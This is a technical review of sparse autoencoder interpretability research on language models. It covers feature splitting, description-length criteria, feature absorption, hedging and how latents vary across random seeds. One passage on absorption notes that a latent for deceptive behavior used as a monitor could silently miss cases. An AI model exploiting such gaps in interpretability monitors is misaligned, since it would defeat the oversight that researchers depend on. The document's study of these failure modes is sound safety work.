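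An ordinary SAE may also be unable to reach the limit, because the theorem assumes each activation can take its ideal value, while an SAE has to compute it with a simple encoder. A "blue square" latent could add the blue and square components of x, subtract 1 and apply ReLU. If each component is either absent or at strength 1, the latent fires only when both are present. But it would also fire on a circle with blue at strength 2. According to a comment under Till's post, a single-layer encoder can't stop latents from firing on nearby directions when inputs differ in magnitude, so several latents would remain active at once. Dorrell also stresses that the conditions describe ideal dictionary learning rather than particular encoders, and that the convex-hull condition is necessary for an optimum but not sufficient.

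### Counting bits instead of active latents

The L1 penalty charges for activation but not for the length of the list. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed charging for both. They imagine using an SAE to send a network's activations to a friend. The decoder has to be sent only once, so with enough data its cost per input is negligible. For each input the sender must say which latents are active and how strongly, which takes at most about

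L0 × (B + log₂ m) bits

where B is the number of bits for one activation and m is the dictionary size. A larger dictionary makes every active latent more expensive to name. An MDL-SAE, named after the minimum description length principle, is the SAE with the shortest description among those that reconstruct the activations well enough.

For a GPT-2 Small SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, which is the result of multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.) They note that the comparison is not quite fair, because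 the SAE captures only 93% of the variance and the other two methods lose nothing. Still, the sparsest dictionary needs more bits than an ordinary SAE.

The criterion also determines when a latent for a combination is worth having. Suppose that two on-off features, A and B, are each present in a fraction p_A and p_B of inputs, and both together in a fraction p_AB. The cost of encoding a latent that is on with probability p is its entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The two options cost

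separate latents: H(p_A) + H(p_B)

with a combined latent: H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB)

The combined latent always lowers L0 by p_AB. But if A and B are independent and each is present in 10% of inputs, it raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. It shortens the description only if B is present in more than about a quarter of the inputs that contain A, compared with the tenth expected by chance. Given enough latents, an L1 penalty would favor the combined latent whether A and B are independent or occur together this often.

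The shorter description still does not always use the original features. In the color example, encoding the six latents separately takes 6 × H(1/3) = 5.5 bits per object, while encoding the nine combinations takes 9 × H(1/9) = 4.5. The combinations give the shorter description here because every object has both a color and a shape. The criterion excludes combinations that occur too rarely to be useful, but it does not show whether a common combination is a unit for the network.

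When concepts are nested, a sender can first say whether an animal is present, and say whether it is a bird only if there is one. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this always takes fewer bits than using separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", although more latents are active. But if 10% of inputs contain an animal and half of those are birds, the number of bits per input only falls from 0.573 to 0.569. An ordinary SAE could not reduce the number of bits this way because it encodes each latent separately.

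They tried the criterion on images of handwritten digits by training SAEs of various sizes to the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small spots, and wide ones with few active latents learned almost whole digits. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Strokes are a sensible way to divide up digits, but the experiment did not test whether a network that recognizes digits uses them. The method also requires training many SAEs and choosing among them, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

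### A plateau in a small network

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. They tested whether larger dictionaries likewise keep finding more features in networks with 64 hidden neurons. The networks had learned three tasks, each of which was to tell whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. These tasks are so simple that the networks could have only a limited number of meaningful features.

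The researchers trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents with different L1 weights. With a weight of 0.1 or more, the number of features leveled off as the dictionaries grew. With a weight of 0.01, it kept rising at every size they tried, and they attribute this growth to splitting. A weight of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

What leveled off was not the number of latents, however. Bereska and colleagues count "effective features" by calculating each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation and then

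F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active latents give F = 4, but if one latent has 97% of the activation and three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. F would rise if latents for six equally common properties were replaced by latents for nine equally common combinations, so the plateau is evidence against continued splitting of that kind. But F could stay nearly flat while the number of rarely active latents grew. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active but F was only 5,600.

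A steady count also doesn't guarantee that the features are correct. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low and learn other mixtures when it is too high. A penalty strong enough to stop the count from growing could therefore still produce mixed features. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing counts only between networks analyzed with the same settings, since the absolute numbers depend on the SAE.

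### Why the results are compatible

The L1 penalty's coefficient, λ, affects splitting in two ways, which can explain why the count stopped growing when the penalty was stronger. A larger λ pushes the SAE to use less activation, which favors separate latents for combinations, but it also raises how large an error must be before another latent is worthwhile. In Dorrell's stopping condition, a larger λ allows larger errors and leaves more inputs near the offset without any latent. As λ approaches zero, almost every ray needs its own latent. Weak regularization should therefore allow splitting to continue for longer, as it did in the experiment.

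The wide-dictionary limit concerns how many latents are needed to minimise the loss when there is no penalty for adding more, while the description-length criterion also counts the bits needed to identify them. Both can be correct for the same activations, but neither determines which features the network uses. In a language model, the first would allow almost one latent per token, and the second would exclude most of these because each is active so rarely.

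Splitting was also more likely to plateau in the small networks because their inputs were strings of bits, which can produce only a limited number of different activations. Language models also represent quantities that vary continuously, and a feature that traces a curve can occupy many latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the total loss is a sum over features, and each feature's contribution depends on how common it is and how many latents it has. A common feature that keeps benefiting from extra latents could therefore keep receiving them while rarer features have none.

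## Feature absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice than ordinary splitting because the general latent stays in the dictionary and still seems to represent the general property. On some inputs that have the property, however, the general latent doesn't fire, and a more specific latent fires instead and supplies the missing direction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

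### A parent, a child and four latents

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy model with four features. The features' directions were perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space, and each feature had a strength of 1 when active. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs, and each of the other three on 5%. The SAE had an L1 penalty and four latents, the same as the number of features. When the features were active independently, each latent learned one of them perfectly.

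The researchers then made feature 1 active only when feature 0 was also active, while keeping it active on 5% of inputs. This makes feature 0 the parent and feature 1 the child, just as "starts with S" is the parent of "short". The SAE still learned the two independent features perfectly, but it did not learn the parent and child correctly. The parent's latent kept the right decoder direction but no longer fired when the child was active. The child's latent fired at the right times, but its decoder direction became a mixture of child and parent.

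| Active features | Share of inputs | Latents active without absorption | Latents active with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input exactly. They differ only in sparsity, which favors the solution with the gap.

The parent's latent sometimes still fires at reduced strength when the child is present, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. When the parent's strength varied, the child's latent could not reproduce every ratio of parent to child, so the parent's latent fired weakly to make up the difference. The parent's latent fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and did not fire at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. They also found partial absorption when 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent.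 The parent's latent then fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, also absorbed the parent.

### What the proof covers

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case. Let p and c be the directions of the parent and the child, and let δ be a number from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The two latents have these weights:

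- parent latent: encoder p − δc, decoder p
- child latent: encoder c, decoder c + δp

When only the parent is present, the parent latent fires at 1 and the child latent at 0. When both are present, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

This is exact for every δ. If P₁ is the probability of the parent alone and P₂ that of both together, the average total activation is

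P₁ + P₂(2 − δ)

In the toy model this equals 0.30 − 0.05δ. The L1 penalty therefore falls steadily as δ rises, so gradient descent can move towards absorption in small steps. The number of active latents falls only when δ reaches 1.

In the proof, the child's decoder direction grows longer as δ rises, whereas researchers usually fix its length at 1. With a fixed length, full absorption lowers the total activation on an input with both features from 2 to 1.41, as for the blue square, rather than to 1. The average in the toy model falls from 0.30 to 0.27, so absorption still has the lower penalty.

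Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only solutions in this one family, with perpendicular features of equal strength and no offsets. It does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. Dorrell's result for unlimited latents does show this for the pair on its own, with decoder directions of length 1 and no offset. The loss is lowest when each input has a single latent pointing in its direction, and full absorption provides such a latent for each of the two kinds of input.

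This doesn't carry over to a language model, where a limited number of latents must represent many features. The best dictionary might have no latent for the child, or it might replace the parent's latent with several narrower ones. Dorrell's convex-hull condition rules out keeping both the parent and a strictly nested child intact, but it doesn't determine which of these alternatives training will find.

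### "Starts with S" and the word "short"

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues chose a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a word whose first letter the model had to supply, which it does very accurately. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the last word, then looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind.

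One of these SAEs, for layer 3, has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a score of 1 would mean that it fires on all such words and no others). Yet it does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on other forms of the word, such as "SHORT".

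The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the activation.

The researchers then tested whether the model used this contribution. They set each latent's activation to zero in turn and measured how much the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. They left the SAE's reconstruction error in the model's activation, so only the removal of the latent could change the output. Removing latent 1085 lowered the relative score by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

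Latent 1085 might have had this effect through a part of its direction orthogonal to the probe direction. To check, they removed the component along the probe direction from the latent and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect. The latent's cosine similarity with the probe direction is 0.12, so the removed component makes up only about 1.4% of the latent direction's squared length, but it accounts for the effect on spelling.

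These experiments show that the network uses letter information when it spells "short", through a direction that also identifies other words starting with S. The letter property is present in the activation even though latent 6510 is inactive. The evidence comes only from a task in which the model has to name the letter, and Shi and colleagues note that it supports absorption for one latent in one dictionary.

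Chanin and colleagues also tried to change which letter the model named by zeroing the latent for the true first letter and activating the latent for another. This often worked in the best SAEs from layers 7 to 9, but the effect varied more than the averages showed, with the answer changing completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain the failures, because zeroing the main latent would not remove any letter information in a more specific latent, but the experiment did not test this.

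### Splits that leave no gaps

Splitting a letter property between latents can be harmless. In a layer 0 SAE, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case L, and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital L. It's easy to predict which one will fire, and the two can be used together to detect the letter in either form.

Chanin and colleagues detect such splits by training a probe on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. They count a new latent as part of a split if it raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised the score by about 0.08, and each later one by less than 0.01. For N, no additional latent made much difference.

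The gap in latent 6510 is different because nothing about the word "short" suggests it would be an exception. Chanin and colleagues call such latents gerrymandered, a word philosophers also apply to artificial categories. The distinction depends on how easily a person can describe what each latent covers. In Dorrell's account, both cases replace a general category with ones that exclude one another.

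Absorption is also easy to miss. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly, and these can't include passages where it should fire but doesn't. If a latent for deceptive behavior had similar gaps, anyone using it as a monitor would miss some cases without any sign that something was wrong.

### How often it happens

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues count cases like "short" as follows:

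1. Find the main latent for a letter, together with any others that form a harmless split.
2. Collect the words on which all of these latents are silent although the probe identifies the letter correctly.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on the model's spelling of those words.
4. Count absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 to the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

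The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. According to Shi and colleagues, the mean rates reached about 0.35. The rates varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. Absorption also occurred in L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and in L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B.

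Chanin and colleagues consider these rates conservative, because the count leaves out cases where the main latent still fires weakly or where several latents share the missing direction. But they chose the thresholds by inspecting the data, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how many of the counted cases are false positives. The method stops working at about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. By that layer, the network has copied the letter information to the position where it produces its answer, so changing the activation at the word itself has little effect.

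Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, changed the measurement so that it works at every layer. Instead of ablating latents, they calculate how much each one contributes along the probe direction. If the main latents contribute M and the absorbing latents contribute A, the score for a word is

A / (A + M)

In the partial absorption described above, the parent's latent fires at 0.22 when both features have strength 1, and the child's latent supplies the other 0.78 of the parent direction. The new score is therefore 0.78. The original method would not count this case because the main latent still fires.

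*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the new measurement as more consistent across layers. But the new measurement no longer tests whether the model uses the contribution. Under its default settings, any latent outside the main group can count as absorbing if it contributes even slightly in the positive direction along the probe. Dictionary directions overlap, so some of the score may come from latents that have nothing to do with spelling. Scores from the two measurements therefore cannot be compared directly.

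They do agree on the trends. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption increased with dictionary size in all seven, but only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE, whose nested dictionaries are trained together. Absorption was also lower at higher L0, where more latents are active, but researchers can't remove it simply by raising L0. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, latents at high L0 fired on more of the right words but also on more of the wrong ones, and none matched the probe.

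The reliability of the SAEBench score is also uncertain. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) repeated SAEBench tests on one SAE with five random seeds and found that the noise in one test reached 39% of the average score. Shi and colleagues report that this audit did not cover absorption.

### When the dictionary is too narrow

Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that smaller ones have a different problem. If an SAE has a latent for one feature but none for another that is correlated with it, the SAE mixes part of the second feature into the first feature's latent.

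The simplest example has one latent and two perpendicular features, a parent and a child. The parent is active on 25% of inputs, and the child is active on a fifth of those. The latent learned mainly the parent's direction, plus a component in the child's direction about a quarter as large.

This happens because tilting the latent toward the child lowers the average reconstruction error. A latent that points exactly at the parent has no error on the 20% of inputs where the parent appears alone and an error of 1 on the 5% where the child is also present, so its average error is 0.05. If the latent is tilted so that its child component is 0.24 times its parent component, it has a small error when the parent appears alone, but its error when both are present falls from 1 to 0.55. The average error falls to 0.038. Dorrell derived this tilt for the "dog" latent.

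A higher L1 penalty did not correct the mixture in this example, because the latent fires on the same inputs either way. It helped when the two features were only weakly correlated and each could appear alone. When the features tended to exclude each other, the latent gained a negative component of the missing feature.

Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder in much the same way, whereas absorption changes the parent's encoder, which learns not to activate when the child does, but leaves the parent's decoder direction correct. Chanin and colleagues used this difference to measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it alongside an unextended copy, and measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones compared with random directions. If an old latent had contained part of a missing feature, that part should leave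 the old latent once the feature had its own.

The dictionaries ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents. The movement was far greater in those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero at any size. The comparison with random directions may overstate hedging, because old and new latents both tend to point where the activations vary most, so any change in the old ones might lie partly along the new ones. The decline with dictionary size is stronger evidence than the small movement that remained in the largest dictionary.

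Choosing a dictionary size therefore means accepting more hedging or more absorption. In the toy models, a single latent learns the parent's direction mixed with some of the child's, which is hedging. With two latents, the parent's latent has the correct direction but doesn't fire when the child is present, which is absorption.

### A related measurement from 2026

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" in *HiPACE* for a different effect, in which a single latent for a general concept such as fruit replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. They ask when this replacement lowers the loss. In their model, each child concept, such as apples, has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the shared parent direction, rᵢ is specific to the child, and α sets the size of the specific part. The vectors v and rᵢ all have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular.

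Suppose that k children are active. Separate latents give an exact reconstruction, and with a penalty of λ for each active latent they cost λk. A single parent latent costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The parent latent is at least as good when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With two active children and α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1, and with four it falls to 0.67. If only one child is active, using the parent latent is never better, because it adds error without reducing the number of active latents. So the result applies to inputs that contain several related concepts, whereas the gap for "short" requires only one child.

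Zhang and colleagues looked for this structure in SAEs for Pythia-160M, using families of nouns from the dictionary database WordNet. For each family, they measured how much more closely the SAE's directions matched the parent concept than the children. As the theory predicts, this difference was smaller in families with a higher estimated threshold. In held-out families, the correlation was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, controlling for family size. Random groups of nouns did not show this correlation. However, they chose a different method of calculating the family direction for each layer, and the layer 6 method did no better than random groups at layer 11.

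They also argue that hedging cannot explain their results, because the encoder and decoder directions of the relevant latents in layer 6 nearly agree, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But *Feature Hedging* argues that hedging should produce close agreement. Their measurements show that SAE directions reflect families of related words, but provide little evidence of how often a general latent fails to fire.

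### Whether the gap belongs to the network

All these measures of gaps in letter latents start from a concept people chose and a probe they trained to detect it. Shi and colleagues note that the rates therefore compare latents with the probe's directions rather than with the network's own units. Perhaps the network has no general unit for "starts with S", and "short" is a unit that includes its spelling. Latent 6510 would then have no gap, and only its label would be wrong. The same question arises for hedging. A network may itself merge correlated features, and a mixed latent could then describe the network correctly.

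The ablation experiments answer part of this objection. Removing the letter property's direction from latent 1085 eliminated the latent's effect on spelling, which should not have happened if the property existed only in the researchers' labels. The direction also came from a probe trained on many words, so the network seems to use much the same direction for "short" as for other words that start with S. An explanation based only on latent 6510 would leave out a case in which the network uses the property.

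However, the ablations don't show that the network treats the letter and the word as separate units. As with the latents for physicists, each word starting with S could be a single unit that shares a component with the others because they have similar effects on the output. Later layers could still read this component from "short", and removing it would have the same effect. The activation is the same whether a researcher describes it as "short" plus "starts with S" or as one unit that contains both.

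A stronger test would replace the S component of "short" with that of another letter. If the network then output the new letter but otherwise processed the word as before, that would be evidence that it uses the letter as a separate variable. The ablations show only that a latent can be inactive while the network uses the direction the latent appears to represent.

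## Different random seeds, different features

Researchers choose the dictionary size and the sparsity rule, so it isn't very surprising that the latents depend on them. But the random seed only determines the initial weights, and nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. If a network had canonical units and SAEs reliably found them, two SAEs that differed only in their seeds would learn the same latents. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the latents recur from one seed to the next.

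### Comparing two dictionaries

The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so a researcher comparing two dictionaries first has to pair up their latents. The simplest rule pairs each latent with its nearest neighbor, the latent in the other dictionary with the most similar decoder direction. Several latents can then have the same neighbor, so if one SAE has two latents for percentages and the other has only one, both may count as matched. The Hungarian algorithm prevents this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, so one of the two percentage latents has to be paired with a less similar latent.

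Under either rule, a pair usually counts as a match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7. That threshold is far above chance, since among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.14. But a similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so matched latents can still differ noticeably.

Some studies report the average similarity instead, which can hide a split between good and bad matches. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair scores 0.80, or that three quarters score 0.95 and the rest 0.35. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore reports the average along with the share of latents above 0.7 and a stricter count that also compares the encoders.

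### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents one-to-one by decoder direction and again by encoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

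Paulo and Belrose added seven more runs on Pythia, and about 35% of latents had no match in any of the eight comparisons. If every latent had the same independent 58% chance of lacking a match in another run, only about 1% would have gone unmatched in all eight. Some latents therefore recur much more reliably than others. The share found in only one run fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that approaches zero.

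Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this variation more precisely by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,384 latents and a k of 64. They used nearest neighbors to match each latent in one SAE to latents in the other 95. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5% (four runs or fewer). About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. These shares are approximate, since another comparison in the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same model, layer and dictionary size.

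As Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then leveled off near 8%. The share of stable latents kept rising, but more and more slowly.

The average of 0.75 is hard to compare with the 42% for Pythia because the studies differ in several ways. Paulo and Belrose used a different model, a dictionary twice as large and the output of a single feedforward layer, while Gerasimov and colleagues used the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The choice between nearest-neighbor and one-to-one matching probably matters little, since each team tried the other's method and got nearly the same matches. The Pythia test is stricter, though, because it also requires the encoders to agree.

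The choice of model alone does not seem to explain the gap. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on layer 7 of a Pythia model of the same size, 57% of the latents recurred in nearly every run. The papers do not separate the effects of the remaining differences.

Such comparisons also require SAEs that start from different weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so similarities among them may partly reflect their shared starting point. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of one SAE design to a shared starting point too.

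### What unstable latents contribute

To test how much unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents from the SAE's reconstruction. Unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, versus 0.44% for stable ones), so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Explained variance barely changed when they removed unstable latents but fell much more when they removed the smaller number of stable ones. The same pattern held for GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation.

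The firing rates also suggest that the unstable latents play a small role. About 1,600 unstable latents that each fire on 0.18% of tokens account for only about three of the 64 latents active on a typical token, compared with about 38 for the stable latents. But these are averages over ordinary text, and a rare latent might still matter a lot on the few inputs where it fires.

The two groups also respond to different things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tro", while a stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

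Unstable latents can still be easy to interpret. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's study responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, so the second SAE had apparently not learned a latent for the country names. Descriptions can also score well for SAEs trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2, even though few of those latents are stable. A good description is therefore weak evidence that another run would produce the same latent.

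How often a latent fires explains part of the difference. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) compared TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and found an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. A latent that rarely fires receives little training, so it may stay closer to its random starting direction. But Paulo and Belrose found many unshared latents that fired more often than the average shared one.

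### Dictionary size, k and the sparsity rule

Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained from different seeds shared a smaller fraction of their features as the dictionary or k grew, and a larger fraction with longer training. They concluded that absorption was probably not the main cause of the differences between seeds, because a higher k reduces absorption and longer training increases it.

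Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed the effect of k but found no consistent effect of dictionary size. As their dictionaries grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and rose from 3% to 4% at layer 10. At layer 7 of the Pythia model, it rose from 6% to 47%.

Experiments with known features suggest why the effect of dictionary size might vary. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE twice as many latents as there were features, its best matches had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true directions, but the average similarity between two runs was only 0.77. With spare latents, different runs can learn different versions of the same feature. When the SAE had only a tenth as many latents as there were features, the average similarity was 0.75 to the true directions and 0.60 between runs. A larger dictionary might therefore improve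 agreement when there are too few latents and reduce it when there are too many. A single dictionary can also have too many latents for common features and too few for rare ones.

The sparsity rule had a clearer effect in GPT-2. The table gives some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results at layer 7 with 16,384 latents.

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
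| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.86 | 0.6% | 76% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 11.8% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 3.4% | 62% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.90 | 3.8% | 60% |

With about 60 active latents, the ReLU SAE was much more stable than the TopK SAE but explained less of the variance. It could match the TopK SAE with a k of 32 only by using almost three times as many active latents. The trade-off between stability and explained variance is not strict, though, because the JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 explained as much variance as the TopK SAE with a k of 80 and had a third as many unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable dictionaries by pooling latents from several runs.

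Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used small dictionaries with an L1 penalty, matched 94% of their latents. But stability does not show that the latents are correct. An L1 penalty favors latents for common combinations, so it could lead every run to learn the same combination even if the network represented the parts separately.

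Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had the highest average similarity between runs, about 0.80 for TopK, while the ReLU SAE had many rarely active latents that lowered its average. Differences in the number of rarely active latents may explain part of the disagreement. The 0.80 figure is a best case because the researchers chose the settings for each SAE type that gave the most similar runs.

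Whether SAEs learn similar features from different seeds also depends on the training objective. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that ReLU SAEs trained to reconstruct GPT-2's activations learned similar directions across seeds, but SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output did not. SAEs trained to preserve both the output and the activations in later layers did learn similar directions. Apparently, many sets of latents can produce the same output, so training on the output alone does not determine which set an SAE learns.

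### Different directions in the same subspace

The SAE loss isn't convex, so it can have many local minima, and the random starting weights influence which one training reaches. Some minima differ only in the order of their latents, and matching latents across runs removes that difference. Paulo and Belrose attribute the rest of the seed dependence to minima that contain different latents, though they had expected more overlap.

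Two dictionaries can have no matching latents and still cover the same space. Suppose the first has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the second has

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3

Both dictionaries consist of three perpendicular directions of length 1, but the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is 0.67. Both reconstruct the activation (1, 1, 1) exactly using three latents with a value of 1 each, so neither the L1 penalty nor L0 favors either dictionary. The first can also reconstruct (1, 0, 0) with one latent, but the second would need latent values of 2/3, −1/3 and 2/3, and an SAE's latents cannot be negative. If the data contained only inputs like (1, 1, 1), the seed could determine which dictionary an SAE learned.

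Gerasimov and colleagues looked for a similar ambiguity in GPT-2 and found that the main directions of one run's unstable latents also captured most of the variation among another run's. A linear classifier trained to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions worked almost as well on a new run as on the original. Its F1 score was about 0.73 for latents that never recurred, compared with less than 0.2 for labeling every latent unstable. The unstable latents thus seem to occupy much the same region in each run.

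However, this region is large. The unstable latents span about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, as measured by effective rank, which counts dimensions by how much the latents use them. Sets of the same number of stable latents span about 620. A random subspace of 480 dimensions would capture about 62% of the average squared length of a random vector, so some overlap between runs is expected by chance. The classifier is better evidence than this overlap that the runs share a specific region.

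The researchers created artificial activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions to test whether features confined to a small subspace could cause instability. They gave 80 features unrestricted directions and placed the other 20 in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the other 20 recurred across seeds only about a quarter of the time and often did not match any one feature well, but the subspaces these latents spanned were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

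Changing the random seed probably did more than rotate the latents within the plane. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, two latents match if they are within about 46 degrees of each other, so a few well-spaced latents in the plane would match almost any other latent there. The low recurrence therefore suggests that many of the learned latents pointed partly out of the plane.

The 20 features were still detectable in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted the contributions of the stable latents. They then sorted the results into 20 clusters. The cluster centers matched the true features much better than the SAE's latents had. So a feature can exist even if SAEs do not learn it consistently. But this method required knowing how many features lay in the plane, which researchers would not know for a language model.

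The artificial example shows one way instability can arise, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable latent in GPT-2. Features represented along curves could also cause instability, because different SAEs might divide the same curve at different points.

### When the data determine the dictionary

A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, apart from the order and scale of its directions. One condition uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Directions are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them equals zero, with weights that are not all zero. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical result that if the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different exact descriptions with at most k active latents each. If an activation had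 two, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions equal to zero, so the spark would be at most 2k.

The 20 features in a plane break this condition. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3, while a k of 8 requires more than 16. The nine latents for combinations of color and shape can fail too. With directions of equal length,

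blue square + red circle = blue circle + red square

These four directions are linearly dependent, so the same activation has two descriptions with two latents each.

The spark condition guarantees a unique description only once the dictionary is fixed. To guarantee that the dictionary itself is unique, a theorem that Song and colleagues adapt also requires suitable examples. It shows that

k × (number of ways to choose k latents from m)²

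examples can be enough. For 16,384 latents and a k of 64, this is more than 10³⁶⁰, while each of the 96 GPT-2 SAEs trained on a billion tokens. Fewer examples may be enough in practice. In a test with 16 features and a k of 3, the formula gives 940,800, but the researchers used only 50,000 examples. The TopK SAE's directions still had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE.

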